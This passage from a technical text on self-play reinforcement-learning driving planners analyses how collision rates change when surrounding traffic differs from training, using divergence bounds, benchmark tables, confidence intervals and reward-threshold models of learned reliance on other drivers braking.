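$$\lvert \eta - \eta' \rvert \;\le\; \frac{2\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

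Here $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are the expected total rewards before and after the change, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward's value shrinks with each step into the future. $\varepsilon$ is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the other agents' old and new action probabilities. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1.0. A planner that earns 1 for reaching its goal could therefore lose all of that reward without violating the bound, even though the other drivers' choices have shifted by only one percentage point. With several other agents, their distances add up and the bound becomes looser. The bound applies to the total reward, so it also can't be used to distinguish a rise in collisions from a rise in timeouts.

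Cryptographers have a similar difficulty, since they need to reason about improbable events such as a successful forgery. Bai, Lepoint and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography*, explain that total variation distance is useful only when it is smaller than the probability of the event in question. They replace it in several proofs with the Rényi divergence, which compares distributions by ratios instead of differences. In its strictest form this is the largest factor $R$ by which any single outcome becomes more probable, and it guarantees that

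$$c' \le R\,c$$

If no possible run is more than three times as likely in the new traffic as in training traffic, the collision rate can at most triple. But such a limit is rarely guaranteed when drivers' behaviour changes. If the new drivers do something that copies of the planner never did, $R$ is infinite.

### Thin safety margins

A shift in a distribution can also multiply the collision rate when collisions lie in its tail. Suppose each run has a safety margin that is positive if the cars stay apart and negative if they collide. Suppose also that the margins follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that every run without a collision succeeds. If the mean margin is three standard deviations above zero, 0.13% of runs end in a collision. If drivers who behave differently reduce the mean to two standard deviations, 2.3% do. The collision rate is then 17 times as high, while the success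 rate has fallen from 99.9% to 97.7%.

The factor depends heavily on the starting point, even though each row below removes the same amount of margin.

| Mean margin, in standard deviations | Collisions before (%) | Collisions after (%) | Collision ratio | Relative fall in success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 43 | 0.1 |
| From 3 to 2 | 0.13 | 2.3 | 17 | 2.1 |
| From 2 to 1 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 7 | 13.9 |

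The planner with the lowest collision rate in training traffic has the highest collision ratio in the table, yet it still collides least after the other drivers' behavior changes. A ratio of 43 may therefore reflect a very low starting rate as well as a fragile policy. A comparison of two planners' collision ratios should start with their collision rates in training traffic.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of relative change for rare events in general. Its sensitivity index is the slope of the logarithm of the event's probability as a model parameter changes. In the example, with the mean margin at three standard deviations, the index is about 3.3 in magnitude. Reducing the mean margin by a tenth of a standard deviation raises collisions by 38% and lowers success by 0.05 percentage points. The Cramér–Rao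 inequality, a standard tool for bounding such slopes, gives an upper bound of 27, which grows without limit as the event gets rarer. Dupuis and colleagues call it "rather useless" for this purpose. Their own bound, which holds for every event of the same probability, is 3.6 here.

The example also shows that a ratio-based distance gives a much tighter limit on the collision rate when the distributions are known. The total variation distance between the two bell curves with means of three and two is 0.38, which limits the collision rate only to 38%. For normal distributions, Bai and colleagues recommend the Rényi divergence of order 2, a kind of averaged ratio. It limits the collision rate to 6.1%, while the true rate is 2.3%.

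The exact factors assume that the margins of trained planners follow a bell curve, which nobody has shown. With a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, moving the mean from three standard deviations to two multiplies collisions by only 4.1. There is some evidence from driving that thinner margins matter. Distelzweig and colleagues put their reward-conditioned planner among IDM cars and switched off its penalty for a time to collision below three seconds. Its mean speed rose by 0.74 m/s, and its at-fault collision rate rose from 3.7% to 4.8%. The test changed the planner's driving style but not the traffic. The section on learned reliance on other drivers covers how self-play training can produce thin margins.

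### When success falls and collisions barely change

Collisions need not increase when the success rate falls. Charraut and colleagues trained a planner on Waymo scenes with Soft Actor-Critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on scenes from nuPlan. They report accuracy, the share of runs without a collision, road departure or traffic-signal violation. Unlike the success rate in BehaviorBench, accuracy doesn't require the planner to reach its destination, so a slow planner can score well. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

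| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Collision (%) | Off road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | 97.26 | 1.76 | 0.83 |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 87.73 | 1.89 | 2.66 |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 95.33 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 76.81 | 7.30 | 1.30 |

When the Waymo-trained planner moved to nuPlan, its accuracy fell by 9.5 points, or 10% in relative terms. Its collision rate rose by 0.13 points, or 7%, which is less than the variation between training runs. Failures became 4.5 times as common, but the share of failures that were collisions fell from 64% to 15%. By subtraction, most of the new failures must have been signal violations, which rose from roughly 0.2% of runs to 7.7%.

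On nuPlan's scenes, the planner trained on Waymo collided slightly less often than the one trained on nuPlan (1.89% against 2.27%), although its accuracy was almost eight points lower. It was breaking the rules at junctions, which its low collision rate did not show.

The move in the other direction did increase the collision rate, from 2.27% to 7.30%, a factor of 3.2. Failures rose faster, by a factor of 5.0, and signal violations again account for most of them. Neither move is strictly a behaviour shift, because the maps, signals and recorded drivers all changed together and the other cars replayed recordings throughout. The experiment still shows that a large loss of success can leave the collision rate almost unchanged when the new conditions mainly cause other kinds of failure.

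Sisask and colleagues found something similar when they tested planners in the CARLA simulator after training them through self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The planners left the planned route in 45% of the scenarios and got stuck in 17%. Yet the better planner, which used a Transformer network, had collision rates broadly similar to those of GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system with about ten times as many parameters. The Transformer planner had 15 collisions with other vehicles across three benchmarks, including three in which another car hit it from behind.

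One way the planner got stuck was by pulling out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. A table of collisions would not include this failure. No collision ratio is available for these planners because Sisask and colleagues don't report how often the planners collided in comparable scenes in their training traffic.

### How precisely the ratio is known

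Higgins and colleagues advise that every estimate should come with a measure of its uncertainty. This matters especially for a ratio whose denominator is five collisions. The usual approximation works with the natural logarithm of the ratio. If the planner has $a$ collisions in $n$ runs in training traffic and $b$ in $n$ runs in new traffic, the standard error of the logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{n}}$$

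With $a = 5$, $b = 40$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.47. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way on the log scale, which means dividing and multiplying the ratio of 8 by about 2.5. The interval therefore runs from roughly 3 to 20, extending further above 8 than below it.

The increase in collisions is therefore well established, but its size is uncertain. The failure ratio of 6.4 is based on larger counts, and its interval of about 4.4 to 9.2 lies inside the interval for the collision ratio. In log replay, the measured collision ratio is 42, with an interval of about 18 to 102. On the random set, which has three baseline collisions, the ratio for IDM traffic is 4.7, with an interval of 1.3 to 16.

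The change in percentage points is known much more precisely. The collision rate rose by 3.5 points in IDM traffic (interval about 2.2 to 4.8), and the success rate fell by 16.7 points (interval about 14.0 to 19.4).

Nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the baseline. In the formula, the five collisions among copies contribute about 0.20 to the sum under the square root, and the 40 among IDM cars only about 0.02. More tests in unfamiliar traffic would therefore hardly narrow the interval. If ten times as many runs in training traffic produced 50 collisions in 10,000 runs, the interval around 8 would shrink to about 5 to 12. The chapter on testing covers the separate calculation of how many runs are needed before a release.

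The formula treats the two sets of runs as independent, but the planner drove through the same 1,000 scenes in both. Higgins and colleagues note that ignoring such a correlation tends to make intervals too wide. It can't make much difference here, because even if all five scenes with a collision among copies were among the 40 with a collision among IDM cars, the interval would only narrow to about 3.5 to 18. Accounting for variation between training runs would widen the interval, which reflects only one trained network.

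## Unfamiliar traffic or harder traffic

A planner may collide more often in new traffic because it never learned how those drivers behave, or because that traffic is harder for any planner. If the second explanation is right, planners with no training in any of this traffic should get worse too. We can check this with BehaviorBench, where Distelzweig and colleagues ran three other planners through the same scenes and eight kinds of traffic as the plain PPO planner.

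Two of the three planners are rule-based. The IDM planner drives the ego vehicle using the car-following formula. PDM, the Predictive Driver Model, won the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge. It assumes that every other car will hold its current velocity for four seconds, and generates 15 candidate trajectories by running the IDM formula with different target speeds. It then scores them for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. It can't change lanes. The third is SMART, the imitation model, which here controls the ego vehicle.

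These are the at-fault collision rates on the interactive scenes, as percentages of 1,000 runs.

| Other drivers | IDM planner | PDM | SMART planner | PPO planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| IDM | 1.7 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| SMART | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Aggressive | 6.9 | 3.4 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Normal | 7.1 | 4.4 | 22.9 | 5.0 |
| Cautious | 11.1 | 6.9 | 35.7 | 5.1 |
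| Mixed | 8.6 | 5.8 | 26.7 | 5.0 |
| Log replay | 3.6 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 21.2 |

### IDM and SMART traffic

PDM had nine at-fault collisions among PPO cars and 17 among IDM cars, an increase by a factor of 1.9. The PPO planner's collisions rose from five to 40, a factor of 8.0. If IDM cars were 1.9 times as hazardous for every planner, the PPO planner would have had nine or ten collisions among them. Its factor is 4.2 times PDM's, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 14. In percentage points, the PPO planner's collision rate rose by 3.5 and PDM's by 0.8, a difference of 2.7 (interval about 1.1 to 4.3).

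The result is clearer in SMART traffic. When the surrounding cars were switched from PPO to SMART, the PPO planner's at-fault collisions rose from five to 46. PDM's rose only from nine to ten, and IDM's stayed at 15. SMART cars seem unlikely to be more dangerous in general, since the switch made little difference to either rule-based planner.

One objection is that PDM avoids collisions by making little progress. It reached its goal in only 30.6% of the interactive scenes among PPO cars and 24.8% among IDM cars, so it met fewer of the conflicts that the PPO planner faced. Dividing by completed trips is a crude correction, but the contrast remains. PDM's at-fault collisions per 100 goals reached rose from 2.9 among PPO cars to 6.9 among IDM cars, a factor of 2.3, while the PPO planner's rose from 0.5 to 5.0, a factor of almost ten. By this measure, PDM was more dangerous than the PPO planner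 among IDM cars and much more dangerous among PPO cars.

The result for IDM traffic does not hold on the easier, randomly chosen scenes. At-fault collisions rose from two to 12 for PDM and from three to 14 for the PPO planner, or by 1.0 and 1.1 percentage points. PDM had the larger proportional increase, but that means very little with so few baseline collisions. There is no sign that IDM traffic affected the PPO planner more than PDM. With SMART traffic, the PPO planner still had the larger rise, 1.4 points against 0.2 for PDM.

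PDM is also a biased baseline, even though it isn't trained. It generates candidate trajectories with the same formula that controls the IDM cars, and nuPlan, where PDM won, uses IDM cars for its reactive tests. PDM's designers presumably chose rules that work in that traffic.

### Cautious traffic

Among cautious drivers, the effects of unfamiliar traffic and harder traffic are much harder to tell apart. Compared with PPO traffic, at-fault collisions rose 7.7-fold for PDM, 7.4-fold for the IDM planner and 10.2-fold for the PPO planner. If the PPO planner's collisions had risen only by PDM's factor, they would have gone from five to 38, but it had 51. The remaining factor of 1.3 has an interval from 0.4 to 4.2, so harder traffic may explain most of the rise when it is measured as a ratio. In percentage points, the PPO planner's collision rate rose least, by 4.6 points, compared with 6.0 for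 PDM and 9.6 for the IDM planner.

But the PPO planner's rate barely depends on which unfamiliar drivers it meets, which is a reason to doubt that conclusion. In the six kinds of new traffic that react to it, its rate stays between 3.6% and 5.1%, while PDM's ranges from 1.0% to 6.9%. Moving from SMART cars to cautious ones, both new to the PPO planner, multiplies PDM's rate by about seven and the PPO planner's by 1.1. If cautious cars were several times as hazardous for every planner, the PPO planner's rate should have risen much more.

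Cautious cars probably cause problems specific to the rule-based planners. These cars stop and wait, but PDM predicts that they will keep moving. A car that brakes from 10 m/s at 3 m/s² stops within 17 metres, whereas a constant-velocity forecast puts it 40 metres ahead after four seconds. PDM corrects the forecast as it replans, but it can't change lanes to get past, and the benchmark always counts a collision with a stationary car as the planner's fault. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute PDM's low goal rate in this traffic to yielding cars that block its way. PDM's 7.7-fold rise is therefore partly due to its wrong assumption that other cars will keep moving, and subtracting all of it from the PPO planner's rise may be too much.

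The fault rules also favour PDM, because they count side contact as the ego vehicle's fault only during a lane change, and PDM follows its lane. The PPO planner often drives across lane lines, so it can be held at fault for contacts that would not count against PDM.

*Apollo World* (2026), Baidu's report on the simulator for its robotaxis, also compares cautious and aggressive traffic, but its figures reflect harder traffic rather than unfamiliar traffic. The ego vehicle and another car collided in 2.1% of runs with the traffic set to its most conservative, 3.8% by default and 15.6% at its most aggressive. Conservative traffic was therefore the safest, the reverse of the order for PDM. The settings explain much of this. The simulator's model generates several likely motions for each car, and the aggressive setting favours those with higher speed, harder turns, and a smaller distance or time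 to collision with the ego vehicle. Because this setting brings cars closer to the ego vehicle by design, a higher collision rate is close to guaranteed.

The Apollo World test was an offline evaluation on scenes that Baidu had selected for dense interaction. The report doesn't assign fault, give success rates for the three settings or make clear what drove the ego vehicle. The sevenfold difference between the extremes shows that traffic can be made harder on purpose, but it can't be used to estimate how well a planner handles unfamiliar drivers.

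### Planners trained by imitation

The SMART planner, which was not trained with reinforcement learning, did much worse when the traffic changed. Among other SMART cars, it was at fault in a collision in 4.3% of the interactive scenes and reached its goal in 44.7%. Among cautious cars, it was at fault in 35.7%, the highest rate of any planner in the benchmark, and reached its goal in 12.0%.

Part of this is again due to difficulty, since the factor of 8.3 is not far above the factors for PDM (6.9) and the IDM planner (7.4) between the same two kinds of traffic. The change from SMART to IDM cars gives clearer evidence that unfamiliarity matters, because the SMART planner's at-fault rate rose by 10 percentage points, from 4.3% to 14.3%, while the rates of the two rule-based planners rose by less than one point. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that the model is badly calibrated for drivers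 who yield. However, the SMART planner was at fault in only 3.5% of scenes among PPO cars, which were also unfamiliar and behave very little like people.

Results from nuPlan suggest the same, though they are given as a closed-loop score from 0 to 100. The score combines progress, safety margins and comfort, and drops to zero if the planner has an at-fault collision or leaves the road. *CaRL* (2025) reports that imitation planners do reasonably well in log replay, the traffic they learned from, but have trouble adapting to reactive IDM cars. Its own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 in replay and 90.6 among IDM cars.

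The imitation planners may also score lower because traffic made up of IDM cars is harder, not only because it is unfamiliar. In *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025), even the recorded human drive scores 94 in replay but only 80 among IDM cars. IDM cars ignore vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so a lane change that worked on the real road can fail in the simulator. A planner that copies people will have the same problem even if it predicts IDM cars perfectly.

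Hagedorn and colleagues then replaced the IDM cars with SMART cars and tested 14 planners. On the standard scenes, imitation planners lost 5.2 points on average and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On a harder set, imitation planners lost less than rule-based ones, 2.8 points compared with 4.5. The reinforcement learning planner from *CaRL* had trained among IDM cars, so SMART cars were new to it. It lost three points on each set, while PDM lost four on the standard set and two on the harder one. Its collision score improved slightly on the standard scenes. These results contradict any general rule that reinforcement learning planners depend on their training traffic. In dense lane-change scenes, the *CaRL* planner's score fell sharply, from 66 to 29, while PDM's fell from 62 to 46, but there were only ten such scenes.

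In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a different learned model to replace the IDM cars that interact most closely with the ego vehicle, and let the remaining cars replay their recordings. The recorded human drive's score rose from 75.9 to 94.3 on random scenes. On hard scenes, PDM fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while PlanTF, an imitation planner, rose from 60.3 to 73.4 and overtook PDM. In the test with SMART cars, by contrast, the human drive had lost four points on the standard scenes and PlanTF had lost one point on the hard set. Peng and colleagues treat their traffic as the fairer test, but it is also closer to the recordings that imitation planners learn from, so those planners' gains could reflect familiarity. In either case, no ranking of traffic types by difficulty holds for every planner.

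### What log replay can and cannot measure

The PPO planner had its highest at-fault rate, 21.2%, in log replay, but this is the most questionable test because the recorded cars can't react.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this fault directly. It tested four planners, which drive from simulated camera and laser data, in 656 pairs of episodes that started from the same state. In one episode of each pair, the other vehicles replayed their recordings. In the other episode, each of those vehicles kept to its recorded path and speed until something blocked it, then braked by the IDM formula and afterwards caught up with its recorded schedule.

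| Episodes with a collision, of 656 | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Ego vehicle at fault | 113 | 139 |

Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 29.7% of episodes in replay to 1.4% in reactive traffic. In replay, 98% of them were rear-end collisions, and the ego vehicle braked hard before only 6%. The share of episodes with an at-fault collision rose from 17.2% to 21.2%, but the interval for the difference runs from −2 to +10 percentage points. This does not establish the claim in Li and colleagues' abstract that replay under-counts the collisions a planner causes. Even if the increase is real, denser traffic could explain it, because the reactive mode also adds cars when fewer than five are moving near the ego vehicle.

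Baidu's comparison in *Apollo World* also found fewer total collisions with reactive cars than under replay. With the company's robotaxi software driving, 7.7% of ordinary scenes ended in a collision under replay and 1.1% with reactive cars. Baidu did not separate the collisions by fault. It had also trained its reactive cars with a heavy penalty for colliding, so they may avoid hitting the ego vehicle more reliably than human drivers would.

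Replay can also be the easier test. *REINS* (2026) tested two planners on recorded motorway traffic and switched cars within 50 metres to IDM once they began to interact with the ego vehicle. The switch raised collision rates slightly, from 6.1% to 6.9% for one planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the other.

The rear-end artefact can't explain the PPO planner's jump to 21.2%, because that figure excludes almost all such collisions. General difficulty can't explain much of it either, because replay raised the at-fault rates of PDM and the IDM planner by only about two percentage points each. That leaves some 18 points particular to the PPO planner. The AETHER result is reassuring about at-fault collisions, but it comes from planners that did not learn in self-play. A planner that relies on other cars to brake can still cause at-fault collisions in replay that a human driver in the other car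 would have prevented.

The PPO planner's rise is 20.7 points in log replay, where the other cars can't respond, and 4.1 points in SMART traffic, where the cars imitate people and react. The 4.1 points are the safer estimate of what would carry over to a road. Some of the other 16.6 points may also carry over, because human drivers are sometimes inattentive and SMART cars may give way more readily than people do.

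### Separating the two explanations

One approach is to keep the traffic fixed and change only the training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on the same 10,000 replayed scenes. One policy learned in plain self-play, while the others were also penalized for straying from a model fitted to between 30 minutes and 30 hours of human driving. The plain policy was at fault for a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.6% to 0.8% for the others. About two thirds of its at-fault collisions were therefore avoidable in the same traffic and can't be attributed to the test. The share of runs that reached the goal without a collision or road departure differed little, at 96.7% for the plain policy and 96.8% to 97.6% for the others.

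Even this doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with human drivers, because the human data also improved driving among copies. With 30 minutes of human data, the rate of all collisions fell from 1.0% to 0.2% among copies and from 2.7% to 2.0% in replay. The policy became safer in both kinds of traffic, but its collision ratio (the rate in replay divided by the rate among copies) rose from 2.7 to about 10.

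*CounterPlay* (2026) further trained a self-play planner on scenarios built around its own past failures. Compared with ordinary continued training, this raised the combined score on BehaviorBench's interactive scenes most in log replay (by 10.0 points), IDM traffic (8.8) and SMART traffic (8.7), and least among cautious cars (5.7), which come from the same family of policies as the planner. So some of the loss in unfamiliar traffic was due to the planner's training rather than the difficulty of the drivers. It is unclear from the combined score whether the gain came from fewer collisions or fewer timeouts.

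A cleaner experiment would train two planners with the same network, reward and amount of practice, one in traffic A and one in traffic B, and test both in both. Write $c_{AB}$ for the collision rate of the planner trained in A and tested in B, and so on. Then

$$U = \frac{c_{AB}\; c_{BA}}{c_{AA}\; c_{BB}}$$

measures unfamiliarity alone. If traffic B triples every planner's collisions, the factor of three enters both $c_{AB}$ and $c_{BB}$ and cancels. If one planner is generally careless, that cancels too. A value of 1 means that training in the test traffic gave no advantage.

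The Nocturne experiment by Cornelisse and Vinitsky comes close to this design, with self-play as A and log replay as B. Its collision rates give a $U$ of 5.1 on the training scenes and 2.1 on new ones. The lower figure is more trustworthy because a policy trained on 200 replayed scenes can memorize the recorded trajectories. The experiment doesn't match the design exactly, because each policy drove among copies of itself in the self-play test, so the two policies faced different cars. Still, on new scenes the self-play policy collided 3.1 times as often in replay as among its copies, and the replay-trained policy 1.5 times as often, which suggests that unfamiliarity and difficulty both contribute.

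Yan and Liu tested two merging policies, each in its own training traffic and in the other's, and neither policy collided in either. Both collided equally often among constant-speed drivers, who were new to both. Those collisions seem to have happened because the traffic was harder, not because it was unfamiliar.

Nobody has published the equivalent for BehaviorBench, although its software already allows IDM cars in training. It would require training a planner by PPO among IDM cars, with the same simple reward and 100 billion steps, then testing it on the same 1,000 interactive scenes in both kinds of traffic. If this planner had at-fault collisions in about 0.5% of runs among IDM cars, the plain planner's 4.0% there would be almost entirely due to unfamiliarity, whereas a rate of about 4% would mean that IDM traffic is harder for a planner of this kind. Each planner would need several training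 runs, since a handful of baseline collisions could otherwise determine the result.

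## How a policy comes to rely on other drivers

At least part of the PPO planner's extra collisions in BehaviorBench came from unfamiliar traffic, since it collided far more often among cars controlled by SMART, while the rule-based planners were hardly affected. The likely cause is how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Pulling out at a junction can succeed because the gap was long enough, or because the other driver braked when it was too short. PPO reinforces pulling out in both cases because they earn the same reward.

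Tang (2020) argued in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* that if the rule-based cars in training always yield to a merging vehicle, the policy will learn to exploit them by driving very aggressively, which could be dangerous among drivers who don't always yield. This was a hypothetical case that Tang did not measure.

### A gap that is safe only if the other car brakes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ego vehicle is waiting to cross a main road and needs 3.5 seconds to clear the lane. A car in that lane is 40 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 15 m/s. If the ego vehicle sets off now and the car keeps its speed, the car will reach the crossing point after 2.7 seconds, while the ego vehicle is still in the lane, and will be 12.5 metres past it after 3.5 seconds. The car therefore has to brake to avoid a collision.

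How hard it must brake depends on when it starts. Write $v$ for the car's speed, $d$ for its distance, $T$ for the time the ego vehicle needs and $\tau$ for the delay before braking. If the car then brakes evenly and is still rolling when the ego vehicle clears the lane, the deceleration it needs is

$$a = \frac{2\,(vT - d)}{(T-\tau)^2}$$

| Delay before braking (s) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) |
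|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.0 | 11.3 |

In the last row the car has only 10 metres left and must stop completely, so the figure comes from the stopping distance instead of the formula. A car with ordinary tyres can't brake that hard even on a dry road.

Copies of a policy are well suited to this kind of entry because they choose a new action every tenth of a second, from accurate positions and speeds, and are never distracted. A copy that reacts within a tenth of a second needs to brake at only 2.2 m/s², about half the hardest braking available to the cars that Sisask and colleagues trained (4 m/s²). A driver with the same brakes who reacts a second late would need the full 4 m/s². Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested in 2024 that copies may drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow.

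An IDM car could also react late because its formula responds only to a vehicle ahead in its own lane. If the ego vehicle takes two seconds to roll forward into that lane, a car that ignores it until then already falls under the last row of the table.

### Why copies give way to each other

In self-play, the driver who brakes is also learning. Under the simple rewards, both cars receive the same penalty for a collision, whoever had the right of way, so a car on the main road gains nothing by not yielding. It learns to brake for anyone who pulls out. As braking becomes more reliable, pulling out leads to a collision less often, and PPO makes it more common. The cars on the main road then get more practice at braking. Training can settle on any behavior that avoids crashes among copies of the policy, whether or not it follows the traffic rules.

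Sisask and colleagues tested which car gives way in 63 scenes they built on their map of Tartu. In each scene, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The trained Transformer policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions. However, the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes and the car on the side road in 41%. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in one scene.

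The two copies presumably coordinated by their positions and speeds, since they evidently weren't using the stop line. In about 37 of the 63 scenes, the main-road car gave up its priority and the side-road car went first. A human driver on the main road might not have yielded. The side-road car might then have stopped, so these scenes would not necessarily have ended in collisions, but the researchers did not test a main-road car that holds its speed. Even among copies, 63 scenes without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 5%.

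The same policy yielded more often to pedestrians. In training, pedestrians walked along fixed paths and never reacted to a car. When Sisask and colleagues had a pedestrian walk over a crosswalk in 64 scenes, the policy yielded in 85% of them, usually by passing behind the pedestrian, although no reward term covered yielding to pedestrians. From a side road, where the other road user was a car that could brake, it gave way less than half the time. The two tests had different geometry, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the result is what one would expect if the policy had learned which road users yield.

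When copies of a policy drive together, avoiding a crash also depends on both drivers. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated driver a random weight between 0 and 1 for the collision penalty. A driver with a weight of 0.1 that crashes at 5 m/s loses 0.15, less than the 0.25 it earns for reaching a waypoint. About 19% of pairs should include a driver with a weight below 0.1, but 49% of the collisions late in training involved one. If one driver's weight was low, the other's made little difference.

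These careless drivers should have taught the policy that others don't always brake. Sisask and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. Some of the failures they describe fit that reading:

- Two of the Transformer policy's 15 collisions with vehicles in the CARLA simulator happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop, and three happened in the oncoming lane while it was passing another vehicle.
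- In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed in CARLA, the policy drove on without stopping and created a dangerous situation.
- Among 56 failures in IDM traffic on Waymo scenes, 11% occurred when the ego vehicle moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or from behind.

Many other failures were unrelated to cooperation. About a third of the 56 involved hitting the road edge, and in another 20% a vehicle appeared in front of the ego vehicle or inside it.

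### When going beats waiting

A simple rule describes when a reward-maximising driver should enter a gap. Let $G$ be the reward for reaching the goal, $C$ the penalty for a collision and $p$ the probability that entering now leads to one. Let $W$ be the value of waiting, which is the average reward the driver goes on to collect if it stays put. If a collision ends the run, entering is worth $(1-p)G - pC$. This exceeds $W$ when

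$$p \;<\; \frac{G-W}{G+C}$$

A policy that earned the highest possible reward in its training traffic would stay within this limit, although PPO never computes it. With the illustrative values $G = 1$, $C = 0.5$ and $W = 0.95$, the limit is 0.05/1.5, or 3.3%.

For example, a manoeuvre that leads to a collision in 0.5% of cases among the training partners is worth 0.9925, so the policy learns to make it. Among new drivers who brake later or less often, it leads to a collision in 4% of cases, eight times as often as in training. Its value falls to 0.94, which is only 0.01 less than waiting, but the policy should now stop making it.

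The policy can't make the correction because its observations don't distinguish the two situations. They include the other car's position, size, direction and speed, but not how readily that car will brake. The Transformer policy from Tartu receives observations only from the current moment. The planner in BehaviorBench has a memory and could in principle use a car's earlier movements to infer how its driver behaves. In training, however, a copy of the same planner drove every other car, so PPO never rewarded it for telling drivers apart.

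The limit depends on the reward. In the table, $W$ is a share of the goal reward, and the penalties include only the fixed amount deducted for a collision. Other reward terms, such as Tang's reward for speed, would change the figures.

| Reward function | $C/G$ | Limit if $W = 0.95\,G$ | Limit if $W = 0.5\,G$ | Limit if $W = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | 0 | 5.0% | 50% | 100% |
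| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple | 0.5 | 3.3% | 33% | 67% |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, complex | 3 | 1.3% | 13% | 25% |
| Tang | 5 | 0.8% | 8% | 17% |

The last column describes a run that is about to time out, when waiting yields no reward. Under the simple BehaviorBench reward, entering at that point has a higher expected reward than waiting, even at a 67% risk of a crash. A policy can learn this only if its inputs indicate that time is running out. Sisask and colleagues avoided the problem by crediting unfinished runs with an estimate of their future reward, so that reaching the time limit does not in itself reduce the reward.

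### A heavier penalty does not correct the estimate

A policy can still come to rely on other drivers when the collision penalty is larger, because the penalty gives more weight to collision risks in training but adds no information about drivers absent from it. In the example, raising $C$ from 0.5 to 3 lowers the limit from 3.3% to 1.3%, but the manoeuvre still passes because its risk in training was 0.5%.

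Two results from Distelzweig and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a second self-play planner with the complex reward, which weights collisions six times as heavily as the simple reward and adds terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Its at-fault collision rate was also low among copies of itself and much higher among IDM cars, and the gap was larger than for the planner trained with the simple reward.

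They also cut the collision weight of their reward-conditioned planner from 3.0 to 0.3 without retraining it. With $W$ at 0.95, that would roughly triple the limit. When the planner drove among IDM cars on the interactive scenes, its at-fault collision rate rose from 3.7% to 4.9%, or by about a third. With 1,000 runs for each setting, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.9 to 2.0, so it is uncertain whether the lower weight increases at-fault collisions.

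The tenfold cut in the penalty had only a small effect, which suggests that many of this planner's collisions came from situations it misjudged. If most had come from risks it weighed correctly and accepted, the cut should probably have had a larger effect. The small effect could also mean that the network responds only weakly to the penalty input.

### Evidence from different training partners

If a policy learns to rely on the drivers around it, changing those drivers should change what it relies on. In an early experiment, Tang trained a policy to merge at a two-way "zipper" junction, where cars from both sides need to change lanes at once. All the other cars in training were IDM cars. Tang then tested the policy in traffic made up half of IDM cars and half of cars driven by the same policy, with 250 runs per test.

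The collision rate rose from 4.0% to 12.4%, a factor of 3.1 (interval about 1.6 to 6), and the success rate fell from 94.8% to 77.2%, a relative drop of 19%. The unfamiliar drivers here were copies of the policy itself. Two cars that have both learned that others make room may well collide when they meet, as in the hypothetical case Tang described. But Tang did not measure how often the IDM cars yielded, and reports that the most common cause of collisions was a sudden stop by the car ahead.

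Cornelisse and colleagues provide clearer evidence in their 2026 study of self-play with human data. Besides their self-play policies, they trained some policies directly against replayed human drivers, who never brake for the ego vehicle. In replay, these policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for the plain self-play policy. Their rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, which do respond to the ego vehicle.

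This result also means that few of the self-play policy's collisions in replay can have been physically unavoidable, since a policy with suitable training could avoid around nine tenths of them. The comparison assumes that the policies were otherwise similar, for example in the amount of training.

*A Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Autonomous Driving in Intersection Scenarios* (2021) switched off the other cars' collision avoidance towards the learning car, so its policy could not learn to rely on them to brake. This was meant to speed up training, since a policy that learns by trial and error learns faster when its errors lead to crashes. The benchmark's traffic moved at 10 to 40 km/h with gaps of 16 to 50 metres. When traffic is moving at 40 km/h, a learning car that needs 3.5 seconds to cross has to find a gap of at least 39 metres, because the other cars will not slow down to lengthen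 it.

The main evidence against such reliance comes from cross-play tests by Wang and colleagues. Their policies succeeded about as often with partners from other training runs as with partners from their own, and the researchers conclude that the gains do not come from "brittle co-adaptation" to particular partners. This rules out strong dependence on conventions private to one training run. The policies could still depend on other drivers braking, because the partners from other runs had also learned to avoid collisions and would brake for a car that pulled out.

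### Hurry

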